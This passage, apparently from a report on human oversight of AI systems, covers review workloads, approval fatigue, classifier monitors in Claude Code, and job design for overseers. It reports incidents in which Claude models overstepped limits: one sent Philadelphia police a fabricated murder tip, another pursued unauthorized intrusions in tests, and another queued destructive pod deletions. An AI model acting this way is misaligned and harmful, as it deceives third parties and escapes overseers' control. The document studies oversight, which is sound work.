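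### Overseeing during, after or before the action

Faas and colleagues, following Baum and Laux, distinguish three temporal modes of oversight on the loop. Each suits a different time budget.

| Mode | When the person acts | Time budget it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | While the system runs | Longer than a slow response by someone on watch | An overseer cancels deletions during the hold |
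| Asynchronous | At intervals, from logs or audits | Longer than the gap between reviews plus the time to put things right | A weekly check of the bin restores the files |
| Anticipatory | Before the system runs, or between runs | Shorter than any human response | A permission setting confines the agent to one folder |

Asynchronous oversight can also be worthwhile when it comes too late for the first person affected, provided that the fault recurs and each instance does little harm. The university tutors in Faas and colleagues' study worked this way, together reviewing at least 40 conversations a week. Suppose each of the 159 students had one conversation a week, and three of each week's conversations contained the same wrong answer. A random sample of 40 would have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. Over three weeks the chance would rise to 93 per cent, but by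 then nine students would have received the wrong answer. That seems tolerable for a statistics exercise but would not be for missed bleeds.

Delayed review has the advantage that nobody has to watch the system as it acts. Faas and colleagues expect it to become more common for that reason, as agents produce more work than anyone can follow live.

Anticipatory oversight lets people do their slow thinking before any time budget starts. Users of agents seem to turn to it early. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed the first days of activity on a Reddit forum for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email. Its members discussed oversight mainly as permissions and limits on what an agent may execute. Such limits take effect instantly, but they only work against mistakes that somebody foresaw.

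### How many cases one person can review

The time a case spends in a queue leaves less time to review it. Gaube and colleagues include the time allocated to reviewing AI outputs among the organisational conditions for oversight, and that time runs out quickly.

Suppose 40 cases arrive every hour and each needs two minutes of review. That is 80 minutes of work per hour, more than one person can do. If the reviewer spends 80 per cent of the hour on cases and the rest on breaks and questions, they have 48 minutes for cases, or 1.2 minutes for each.

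The reviewer can read some of the cases properly or rush through all of them. At two minutes each, 48 minutes is enough for 24 cases and leaves 16 unread. If the reviewer picks the 24 at random and has a hit rate of 0.8 on them, they catch 48 per cent of all errors. Rushing through all 40 at 1.2 minutes each is better only if the hit rate stays above 0.48, which an organisation can measure. If the reviewer picked the riskiest cases instead, rushing would need a higher hit rate to be better. The organisation can't let the unread cases pile up, because after an eight-hour shift there would be 128 of them, more than five hours of further work.

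Even when the work fits into the hour, a reviewer with little slack keeps cases waiting. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

ρ / (1 − ρ) × s

where ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy and s is the average review time. With two-minute reviews, the wait is 8 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, 18 minutes at 90 per cent and 38 minutes at 95. A manager who raises utilisation from 80 to 95 per cent gets about a fifth more reviews and nearly five times the delay. Two reviewers who shared the 40 cases would each be busy two thirds of the time, and the average wait would be less than two minutes.

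Operators of refineries and chemical plants faced this problem long before overseers of AI agents did. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms. The industry has since adopted numerical limits. *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191), a guide from a British association of equipment users, rates a long-term average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, one every 5 minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly sets the acceptable average at about 6 an hour and the manageable maximum at about 12, and defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

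Forty cases an hour is more than three times that manageable maximum, but the comparison is loose. An alarm interrupts someone who is also running a plant, whereas a full-time reviewer has no other task and may clear an easy case in seconds. The alarm limits seem more relevant to people who supervise agents alongside their own work. Waghmare and Sufi's strictest policy required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary agent run. If a person can handle 6 such requests an hour, they can supervise fewer than four runs an hour.

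### Approving each action or watching with a stop control

An agent can ask for permission before every action, or it can act while an overseer watches and can stop it. Asking first gives the overseer as long as they need to decide, because the agent waits for an answer. Monitoring doesn't delay the work, but it protects only against harm that develops more slowly than the overseer responds.

Approval may therefore well be the safer arrangement for rare, irreversible actions, but it becomes less reliable when requests are routine. In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

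Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if one request in a hundred were dangerous. The same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

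A test with a deliberate error is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline similar to the one in research on people keeping watch for long periods. The testers might be more careful at work, since none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

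Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action instead of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them as a second check would have caught about 5 per cent of its misses. A human reviewer adds little to an automatic filter if the commands that get past the filter also look harmless to the human.

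These are hit rates only, and measuring the classifier's sensitivity would also require the share of safe commands it blocked. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

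Automatic checks are faster than any human reviewer. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran, which a person watching the screen would have had only moments to do.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several groups of customers. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves. Keeping these reviews rare should help, but even the early catch rate of 17 per cent would be poor protection. Someone who approves a change to a live system needs more evidence than the text of one command, and time to examine that evidence.

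Many users had already stopped approving every action. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In the company's February 2026 study of Claude Code, summarised by Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

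People may learn to replace approval with monitoring, but part of the increase in interruptions could follow from the change of mode. Someone who approves each action can reject it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder also regards the difference as small. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own engineers fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Either better work by the agent or less attention from the engineers would explain the drop.

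The length of the turns limits what monitoring can do. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study. An overseer as slow as the one in the file example would be too late to stop half of all turns, even if the fault appeared at the very start. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Short turns need limits set in advance or effects that someone can undo, while long ones need an alert that calls the person back with enough of the time budget left to understand what they find.

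### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page had a form for tips, and the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer.

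Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the submission and another 9 to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

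Nobody had forwarded the tip to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal", which seems fair, but the company's oversight did not contribute to that outcome. If the tip had reached a detective, the time budget would have ended when the detective acted on it, perhaps within days. A false tip is easy to correct if the police learn that it is false before then, so the nine days between finding the tip and reporting it matter as well as the 72 days.

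Anticipatory oversight had also failed to cover ordinary forms. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but not from submitting other forms. A block on form submissions, enforced outside the model, would have prevented the tip without anyone having to notice it.

Reviewing everything sooner is difficult at the scale on which Anthropic tests its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, so Anthropic did not identify a January incident until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million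 flagged. A person spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 300,000 hours, or roughly 190 years of full-time work.

After the police tip and the related cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Until then, a model in these tests cannot send anything to a real website, even if a reviewer takes a long time to read the transcript.

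## The overseer's authority, attention and workload

Suppose the head-CT software clears a scan with a bleed, and the screen shows the radiologist everything needed to see the mistake. The patient may still wait too long. The radiologist may lack permission to act because only the head of department can change the software's ranking. They may lack time because they have one minute per case, or skill because they have relied on the software for so long that they no longer notice faint bleeds. Or they may see the bleed but be discouraged from acting because every disagreement with the software requires a written report and their shift ended ten minutes ago. A better display wouldn't solve these problems. Time per case depends largely on staffing, as the previous section showed, while permission, skill and the incentive to act depend on how the organisation designs the overseer's job.

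### Authority on paper and in practice

An overseer has real authority if their decision changes what happens and they can make it without being punished. Sterz and colleagues describe pseudo-options, such as a decision that the workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line for no reason. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. If workers expect to lose their jobs for stopping the line, they won't press the stop button even though it works. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) quotes a hospital administrator as saying, "If I'm responsible when AI fails, I need veto power without retaliation."

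The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had a milder version of the problem. Several felt they had little control over how their coding agents worked. One used an agent that another team had set up, and could reject its work but had no say in which model it ran on. When the agent went off course, new instructions rarely corrected it, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

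### The drone experiment

Software can also narrow an overseer's authority by removing options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as a low battery or trees ahead. Ten seconds later the screen showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one.

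On each of the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

Overseers with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. All four groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so the overseers who felt less responsible did not assign more responsibility to the developer.

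The group with one action also saved the most drones and decided fastest, because its only action was always right. Participants with four or two actions were not significantly more accurate than those with six. When the AI leaves only one action, the human adds nothing to its accuracy. If that action had been wrong on one flight in ten, these participants would have lost those drones even if they had noticed the mistakes, because their only alternative was to reject the action, which could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a pseudo-choice. Across all groups, participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

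The researchers conclude that designers may remove unsuitable actions as long as a meaningful choice remains. However, the last flight complicates this conclusion. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants with six actions felt more responsible for it than participants with one. Those with six had made real choices on the earlier flights and could not know that this one was different. Still, the result suggests that feeling responsible is poor evidence of having authority, and that a few buttons that change nothing might be enough to make an overseer accept the blame.

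*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the same experiment, covers motivation. Participants with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six. In the fitted model, the gap in meaningfulness between the groups with one and six actions grew from 0.3 points on a seven-point scale after the first flight to 0.7 after the ninth. The experiment took about 40 minutes, so it cannot show whether the gap would keep growing over months of work.

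Among people who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy. This doesn't establish that autonomy improves decisions, because participants learned whether each drone had survived before they rated their autonomy, and success may have made them feel more in control.

People who lose control over decisions may also try to regain it in other ways. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some began manipulating the details to influence the decision, which left the bank without an independent human check or reliable data.

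### Five features of a good oversight job

The SMART model, which Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight developed in work psychology, describes good work as stimulating, mastery-oriented, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Faas and colleagues apply it to oversight. Each feature has a corresponding danger:

| Feature | What it means for an overseer | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and has a clear purpose | Attention drifts, and the overseer accepts outputs out of habit |
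| Mastery | The overseer understands the AI and their own role, and gets feedback | The overseer applies the wrong standard or repeats the same mistakes |
| Autonomous | The overseer has some control over how and when to work | The overseer approves mechanically or works around the system |
| Relational | The overseer has contact with colleagues and the people affected | Harm becomes abstract, and there is nobody to ask about hard cases |
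| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and duties do not conflict | The overseer hurries or neglects one duty for another |

A dull job can cause false alarms as well as misses. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may override the system's outputs just to feel needed. The last column of the table is mostly inference. Meta-analyses link autonomy at work to motivation and job satisfaction, but most research on oversight jobs proposes design requirements without testing them.

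### Three months with eight tutors

The study of university tutors cited in earlier sections examined all five features in a real job. The eight tutors were advanced students who also taught tutorials and graded exercises. Over the lecture period, the AI assistant had 2,493 interactions with the 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved.

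One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended one-hour workshops after weeks 6 and 12. None of the researchers was on the course's teaching team, which made it easier for the tutors to complain.

At the first workshop, the tutors had few complaints about their freedom or workload. They disliked the repetition, did not know what standard to apply and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One enjoyed reporting a real fault, calling it "a dopamine hit". Another said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

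In week 9 the researchers introduced five new interface features and changed the assistant's behaviour, which left about three weeks to try everything out.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length | Helped: seven tutors valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | Helped: it created a sense of community |
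| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Helped somewhat, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| New AI behaviour | Changed the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' feedback | Helped somewhat, but it happened only once |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Little need for its intended purpose, though one tutor used it to discuss hard cases with colleagues |
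| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student in a chat | Made some corrections more direct but created little connection, since students were anonymous and could not reply |

The questionnaires only partly match what the tutors said. Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors between the workshops and stayed the same for the eighth. But all but one rated the task as no more relational than before, even though they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made tutors notice how little contact they had with students. Ratings of tolerability also fell somewhat, perhaps because the tutors' own courses became more demanding towards the end of term.

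The tutors continued to doubt their impact because their comments had only one visible result, the single update, which told the assistant to explain less and give less revealing hints. A comment written in week 10 therefore changed nothing for the students using the assistant at the time. The researchers call this an oversight problem, not an interface problem. A progress display could have shown the tutors how much influence they had, without increasing it.

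The lack of an agreed standard made the doubt worse. One tutor noticed that they had seen a problem in one chat and its opposite in another. If one tutor wants longer hints and another wants shorter ones, more feedback cannot settle how the assistant should behave. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to decide.

Eight people are enough to uncover problems designers had not expected and to show how people use and misuse a feature in practice. One tutor, for example, used student messaging to write corrections addressed to the AI. Eight people is too few to estimate how common these problems are among overseers.

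Without a control group, the study also cannot show what caused the rise in mastery. If each rating that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise by chance once in 128 times. But the tutors influenced one another, so their ratings were not independent. All six changes were also introduced together, and three more weeks of practice could also have helped. The study measured how the tutors experienced their work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it remains unknown whether the changes made the oversight more effective.

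### Losing the skill to disagree

Overseers who stop doing a task themselves may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Ehsan and colleagues spent a year studying this in radiation oncology, at a hospital group with five sites that had introduced an AI system to draft treatment plans. These plans set radiation doses to destroy tumours and spare healthy tissue. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed people thinking aloud as they worked in 52 sessions.

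Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the plans improved slightly. But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. When a couple of them drew up a plan without the AI in a workshop, it took them longer than it used to.

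This evidence suggests skill loss but does not measure it. The exercise was informal, and the researchers report no timed test from before the AI arrived and no comparison with staff who never used it. People can also feel rusty because a tool has raised their standards. Still, the participants had little reason to exaggerate their decline, and Ehsan and colleagues cite other research in which endoscopists became worse at working without AI.

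Skill loss also weakens the incentive to check. In the earlier example, a check was worth 8 units when the overseer caught 80 per cent of errors. If the overseer's hit rate falls to 50 per cent, the same check is worth 5 units, so spending 5 units on it no longer brings a net gain. An overseer who then checks less gets less practice, and the hit rate may fall further, even though speed and throughput can still look excellent.

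New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. One senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy, because experience had taught them what the AI would miss. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the system even in complex cases. A software developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but this was a weak check because, as they admitted, they were no judge of Go.

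Even experienced developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Many took shortcuts by skimming the code, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The earlier experiment with hidden defects showed that relying on passing tests is risky.

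These interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, and longer tasks could make review even harder.

Some of the radiation specialists invented their own ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet makes people form a judgement before they see the answer and gives them immediate feedback. However, it rewards them for predicting the AI rather than for recognising a good plan. A hospital could add a few cases where experts agreed the AI was wrong.

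The hospital group also tried a shared log that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Participants said that seeing colleagues override the AI helped them avoid accepting its plans too quickly. The log could also record facts missing from the AI's data, such as visa restrictions that may limit a foreign patient's treatment options. But learning from a colleague's correction doesn't give someone practice at the task, and the researchers did not test whether the log preserved manual skill.

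### When the job rewards quick acceptance

An overseer's incentives often favour accepting the AI's output. An administrator in the study by Ehsan and colleagues said that the board wanted a 20 per cent rise in productivity while clinicians wanted quality. When a physicist argued for time to practise manual planning, another administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Managers who fill all the saved time with extra patients leave none for practice, and they may plan next year's staffing on the assumption that nobody needs any.

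Paperwork can have the same effect. The radiologist in the section on detecting errors flagged 65 of 1,000 outputs, and 49 of those flags were false alarms. If every flag requires a ten-minute report and acceptance requires one click, the radiologist spends nearly 11 hours writing reports, mostly about outputs that were right. A tired radiologist therefore has a good reason to accept doubtful outputs. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must report every override may hesitate to override the system when they think they cannot explain the decision well.

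The reports provide a useful record, and having to explain a decision can make people more attentive. Instead of abolishing the reports, a hospital could ask for one short reason after every override and after a random sample of acceptances. It could also judge its staff on missed errors and false alarms as well as speed. Rewarding staff for the number of overrides would be a mistake, because it would mostly lower their threshold for flagging.

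Staff can have their own reasons to override the AI too often. Participants in the radiation study used the shared log to argue against job cuts, and one said the AI had missed 23 violations of dose limits in a month. If the count was right, the hospital needed to know. But a dosimetrist described each documented rejection as "building a case file for my own necessity". Someone whose job depends on the AI's failures has a motive to find them even where there are none. To check for this, the hospital could have specialists review a sample of overrides without knowing who made them.

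The consequences of a mistake also affect how closely people check an agent's work. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* read and approved every line of an agent's code, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Both choices make sense, but if a prototype later becomes a product, someone then needs to review its code.

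### Several overseers for one decision

Adding a second overseer can help with fatigue or fading skill, but the benefit shrinks if each overseer relaxes because the other is there. If two radiologists each catch 80 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 96 per cent. If relaxing lowers their hit rates to 50 per cent each, the pair catches 75 per cent, fewer than one attentive radiologist would. In this example, each must catch more than about 55 per cent for the pair to do better than one attentive radiologist.

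Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors if they have the same training or see each other's verdicts first. A second opinion adds most when the reviewer forms it before reading the first. This conflicts with the shared log, which exists to show reviewers their colleagues' reasons. A hospital could have the second clinician record a judgement before opening the log.

Ehsan and colleagues worked with staff on safeguards of this kind. In one scenario, a plan approved with a single click and no written reason could not go ahead until a second clinician had reviewed it. The system then stored that clinician's name and reasons with the plan. Seven people from healthcare and ten from software development tried out the wider set of safeguards in workshops and found it useful. The cases were imagined, so the workshops cannot show whether a second reviewer on a busy ward would catch more errors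 or soon agree out of habit.

Recording a reviewer's name helps only if that person knows which part of the decision is theirs. Two clinicians who both "review the plan" can each assume that the other checked the dose to the spinal cord. The hospital could assign that check to one of them and the tumour dose to the other, and specify who decides when they disagree. On Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, signing a plan does not make a second reviewer responsible for its risks if they have no time to open it.

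## Finding out what stakeholders need

If the head-CT hospital wanted to redesign its oversight, it would have to find out which fields on the worklist radiologists actually read, how long they have for each scan at three in the morning, and whom they would tell if the software kept missing bleeds after surgery. No one person knows all of this, and a designer who asks only the head of radiology will probably hear only how the work is supposed to be done.

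### Whose needs count

Stakeholders are the people who operate, oversee or build an AI system, answer for it, or feel its effects. Each group knows something that the others don't:

| Stakeholders | In the head-CT hospital | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Radiologists who check the software's results | Which results look wrong, and which checks they skip on a busy night |
| Operators | Emergency clinicians who act on the results | What they do about a flagged scan before the written report arrives |
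| Developers | The vendor's engineers | Which patients were scarce in the training data, and what else the software could display |
| Managers | The head of department | How many radiologists the hospital can pay for, and who may suspend the tool |
| Auditors | Compliance officers | What evidence would later show that someone had checked a scan |
| Affected people | Patients and their families | What happened after they went home |

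Patients are easy to leave out because they have no part in running the system. But if a hospital misses a bleed and sends the patient home, it may never learn of its mistake if another hospital treats them. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues summarises a talk by Motahhare Eslami, who studies how ordinary users investigate algorithms on online platforms. These users often find harms that formal audits miss. CT patients can't experiment with the software this way, so the hospital would have to ask them what they know, for example by phoning a sample of them a month later.

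These groups can also want incompatible things. An auditor would like a recorded decision on every scan, while a radiologist would like fewer clicks. One of the seminar's working groups suggested that interfaces and tools should differ between oversight roles.

### Observing, interviewing and walking through scenarios

Observation shows what people do at work, including things they would not think to mention. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), two researchers joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. Afterwards they interviewed clinicians for 10 to 20 minutes about the hardest cases of the day. When there was time, they also asked how the clinicians would treat two example patients, which let them compare different clinicians' reasoning about the same cases.

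Observers may not see rare events. If the head-CT software gets 2 per cent of scans wrong, someone who watches a radiologist read 50 scans has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

Interviews about past failures fill part of this gap. One approach is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks the person to describe a difficult incident they handled, and listens to the whole story once. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the points where the person made a decision or began to see the situation differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they expected and what else they considered. The last questions are hypothetical, such as whether a newcomer would have noticed the same thing.

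A radiologist might mention in such an interview that a surgical clip at the edge of the image made them distrust an "all clear". But people remember events as tidier than they were, and they can't describe a bleed they missed and never heard about.

Endsley's goal-directed task analysis begins with people's goals. The analyst breaks each goal into decisions, then asks experts what someone must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. Other experts then correct the analysis. For example, if the goal is that no patient with a bleed waits too long, one decision is whether to move a scan up the list, which depends partly on when someone would otherwise read it.

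This method can uncover a need for information that no screen has shown, because it doesn't start from the existing screen. It also tends to produce a long list of information needs, with little indication of how much a tired person could take in.

In a scenario walk-through, people imagine doing a job that may not exist yet. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) used one in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* to design a screen for operators who help automated cars remotely. Nine experts imagined that a car in their fleet needed help. Each was given a chart of five stages, from self-driving to human control and back, and filled in what the car and the operator would do at each stage. They then rated 57 pieces of information for every stage as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2).

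The ratings show that needs can change within a single task. The five experts who imagined steering the car remotely rated the AI's confidence score 1.2 on average for the handover to the operator, but only 0.4 for the period when the operator was driving.

The other four experts imagined giving the car instructions instead of steering it, and the researchers designed their screen for that task. They generally kept items with an average rating of at least 1. They left off the confidence score, which averaged 0.75 and would have qualified if one expert had rated it one step higher.

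Wolf and Diermeyer then had 36 people try two versions of the screen in a click-through simulation. The average time was 77 seconds with the full version and 65 seconds with the version that hid some items while the car drove itself. But everyone used the full version first, in the same scenario, so practice may explain the gain. The scene also had no moving traffic, so the test could not show whether an operator would notice a pedestrian.

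### Filling in the oversight template

A structured template helps an organisation find gaps in its plans. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into one, which people fill in as follows:

1. Decide which parts of the framework matter for the project: the task itself, and real-time, systemic or compliance oversight.
2. Identify the parts for which you or your organisation are responsible.
3. Describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. Then describe the oversight task, its technology, its personnel and its organisation.
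4. For each level of oversight, write down how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

In their hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. The software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The completed template describes three oversight roles:

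| Overseer | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Transcription errors and audio quality for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Benchmarks and fairness measures across groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring or suggest solutions |

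Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed the risk of diffused responsibility mentioned earlier. Gaube and colleagues don't say which two overseers it concerns, but the completed template suggests how it could arise among all three. Suppose the hiring manager sees a garbled transcript, ignores the score and reports the problem. The technician finds the benchmarks within bounds and assumes the problem was one bad recording. The compliance officer waits for the technician to find a pattern. Although all three have done their jobs, the software keeps giving some applicants unfairly low scores.

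In the hiring example, two people could stop the scoring, but neither is required to. The template has entries for each overseer's authority and decision thresholds, but in this example the authority entry is missing and overseers are all instructed to intervene at their own discretion. A manager who reads the form can see what is missing and assign the decision to someone. The air traffic control example lists a similar risk of unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors.

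A template can only organise what the people filling it in already know. Here, co-authors with expertise in each field filled it in, rather than staff at a real company. The form has a heading for people affected by the AI, but the hiring example describes only the hiring manager there. It mentions applicants as a source of data and as possible victims of discrimination, but doesn't consider what they might know or need.

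### Twelve people check an AI's grading

In co-design, people who know the work help design the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with two groups of computer scientists and two of psychologists. Each group had three members, and all twelve had graded student work. The groups met twice, for two hours each time.

At the first meeting, participants checked a language model's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then described their experiences on sticky notes and sorted the notes to work out what an overseer needs. At the second meeting, they brainstormed solutions and built a paper prototype of an interface.

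One programming question, which asked when a short function would stop running, shows how little time 15 seconds is. The correct answer was that it stops if the input x is odd and at least 5. One answer said it stops whenever x is at least 5, and the AI gave it 0 out of 2 points. To judge whether this is fair, an overseer has to compare the answer with the solution and decide whether a partly correct condition deserves any credit.

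Even so, most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, because it meant doing the original job plus an extra one. The printed answers looked like an ordinary exam, which led one psychologist to revert to "old habits". Participants were also unsure what they were responsible for, and one group felt students were owed a human assessment. Another participant pointed out that they knew very little about the AI, which made it harder to concentrate on overseeing it.

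On reflection, they preferred to check only some of the answers, such as unusual ones, those with zero or full points, or those of students who had narrowly failed. Which answers they checked affected how they felt. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another tried to keep students from failing because of an AI error and had a better experience. But if every overseer did the same, overly generous grades would go uncorrected.

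The groups arrived at four requirements. Overseers should understand their role, understand what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions, make a meaningful contribution, and have contact with other people and with the AI.

Because of the first requirement, two groups left out the "accept" button and kept only a button to finish the whole task. A button beside each answer implies that each answer needs a decision, which encourages people to grade everything again. One of the two groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

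Leaving out the button makes the work harder to audit. If overseers do nothing when they agree with a grade, the record can't show which of the 82 answers they checked. A student who appeals might want to know whether an overseer checked theirs. The software could log which answers the overseer opened, although opening an answer doesn't prove that someone read it carefully.

The researchers used the SMART model from the previous section to turn the findings into twelve design considerations:

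| Group | What designers should consider | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise; a "change grading" button without an "accept" button |
| Autonomous | Freedom over timing; freedom over method | Saving an answer for later; sorting and grouping answers |
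| Relational | Contact with peers, with affected people and with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for odd answers; encouraging comments for students; a human-like AI |
| Tolerable | A manageable workload; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to grade an answer again instead of correcting it by hand |

Some of these considerations conflict. A display of how many answers remain unchecked gives useful feedback, but it can also make overseers feel they should check every answer.

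The instructions may have influenced what participants said. Before they began, the researchers told them that overseeing an AI can be "very tiring, frustrating, and hard", and asked them to think about which strategies they would enjoy. This may help explain why they reported frustration and wanted the work to be more fun. The instructions less easily explain the wish to regrade everything, because the researchers had told participants that the AI had already done the grading.

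The study also didn't measure how many wrong grades participants caught, or whether the prototypes would have helped them catch more. The twelve considerations offer good ideas for improving the job, but there is no evidence yet that following them makes oversight more effective.

### When a request doesn't improve oversight

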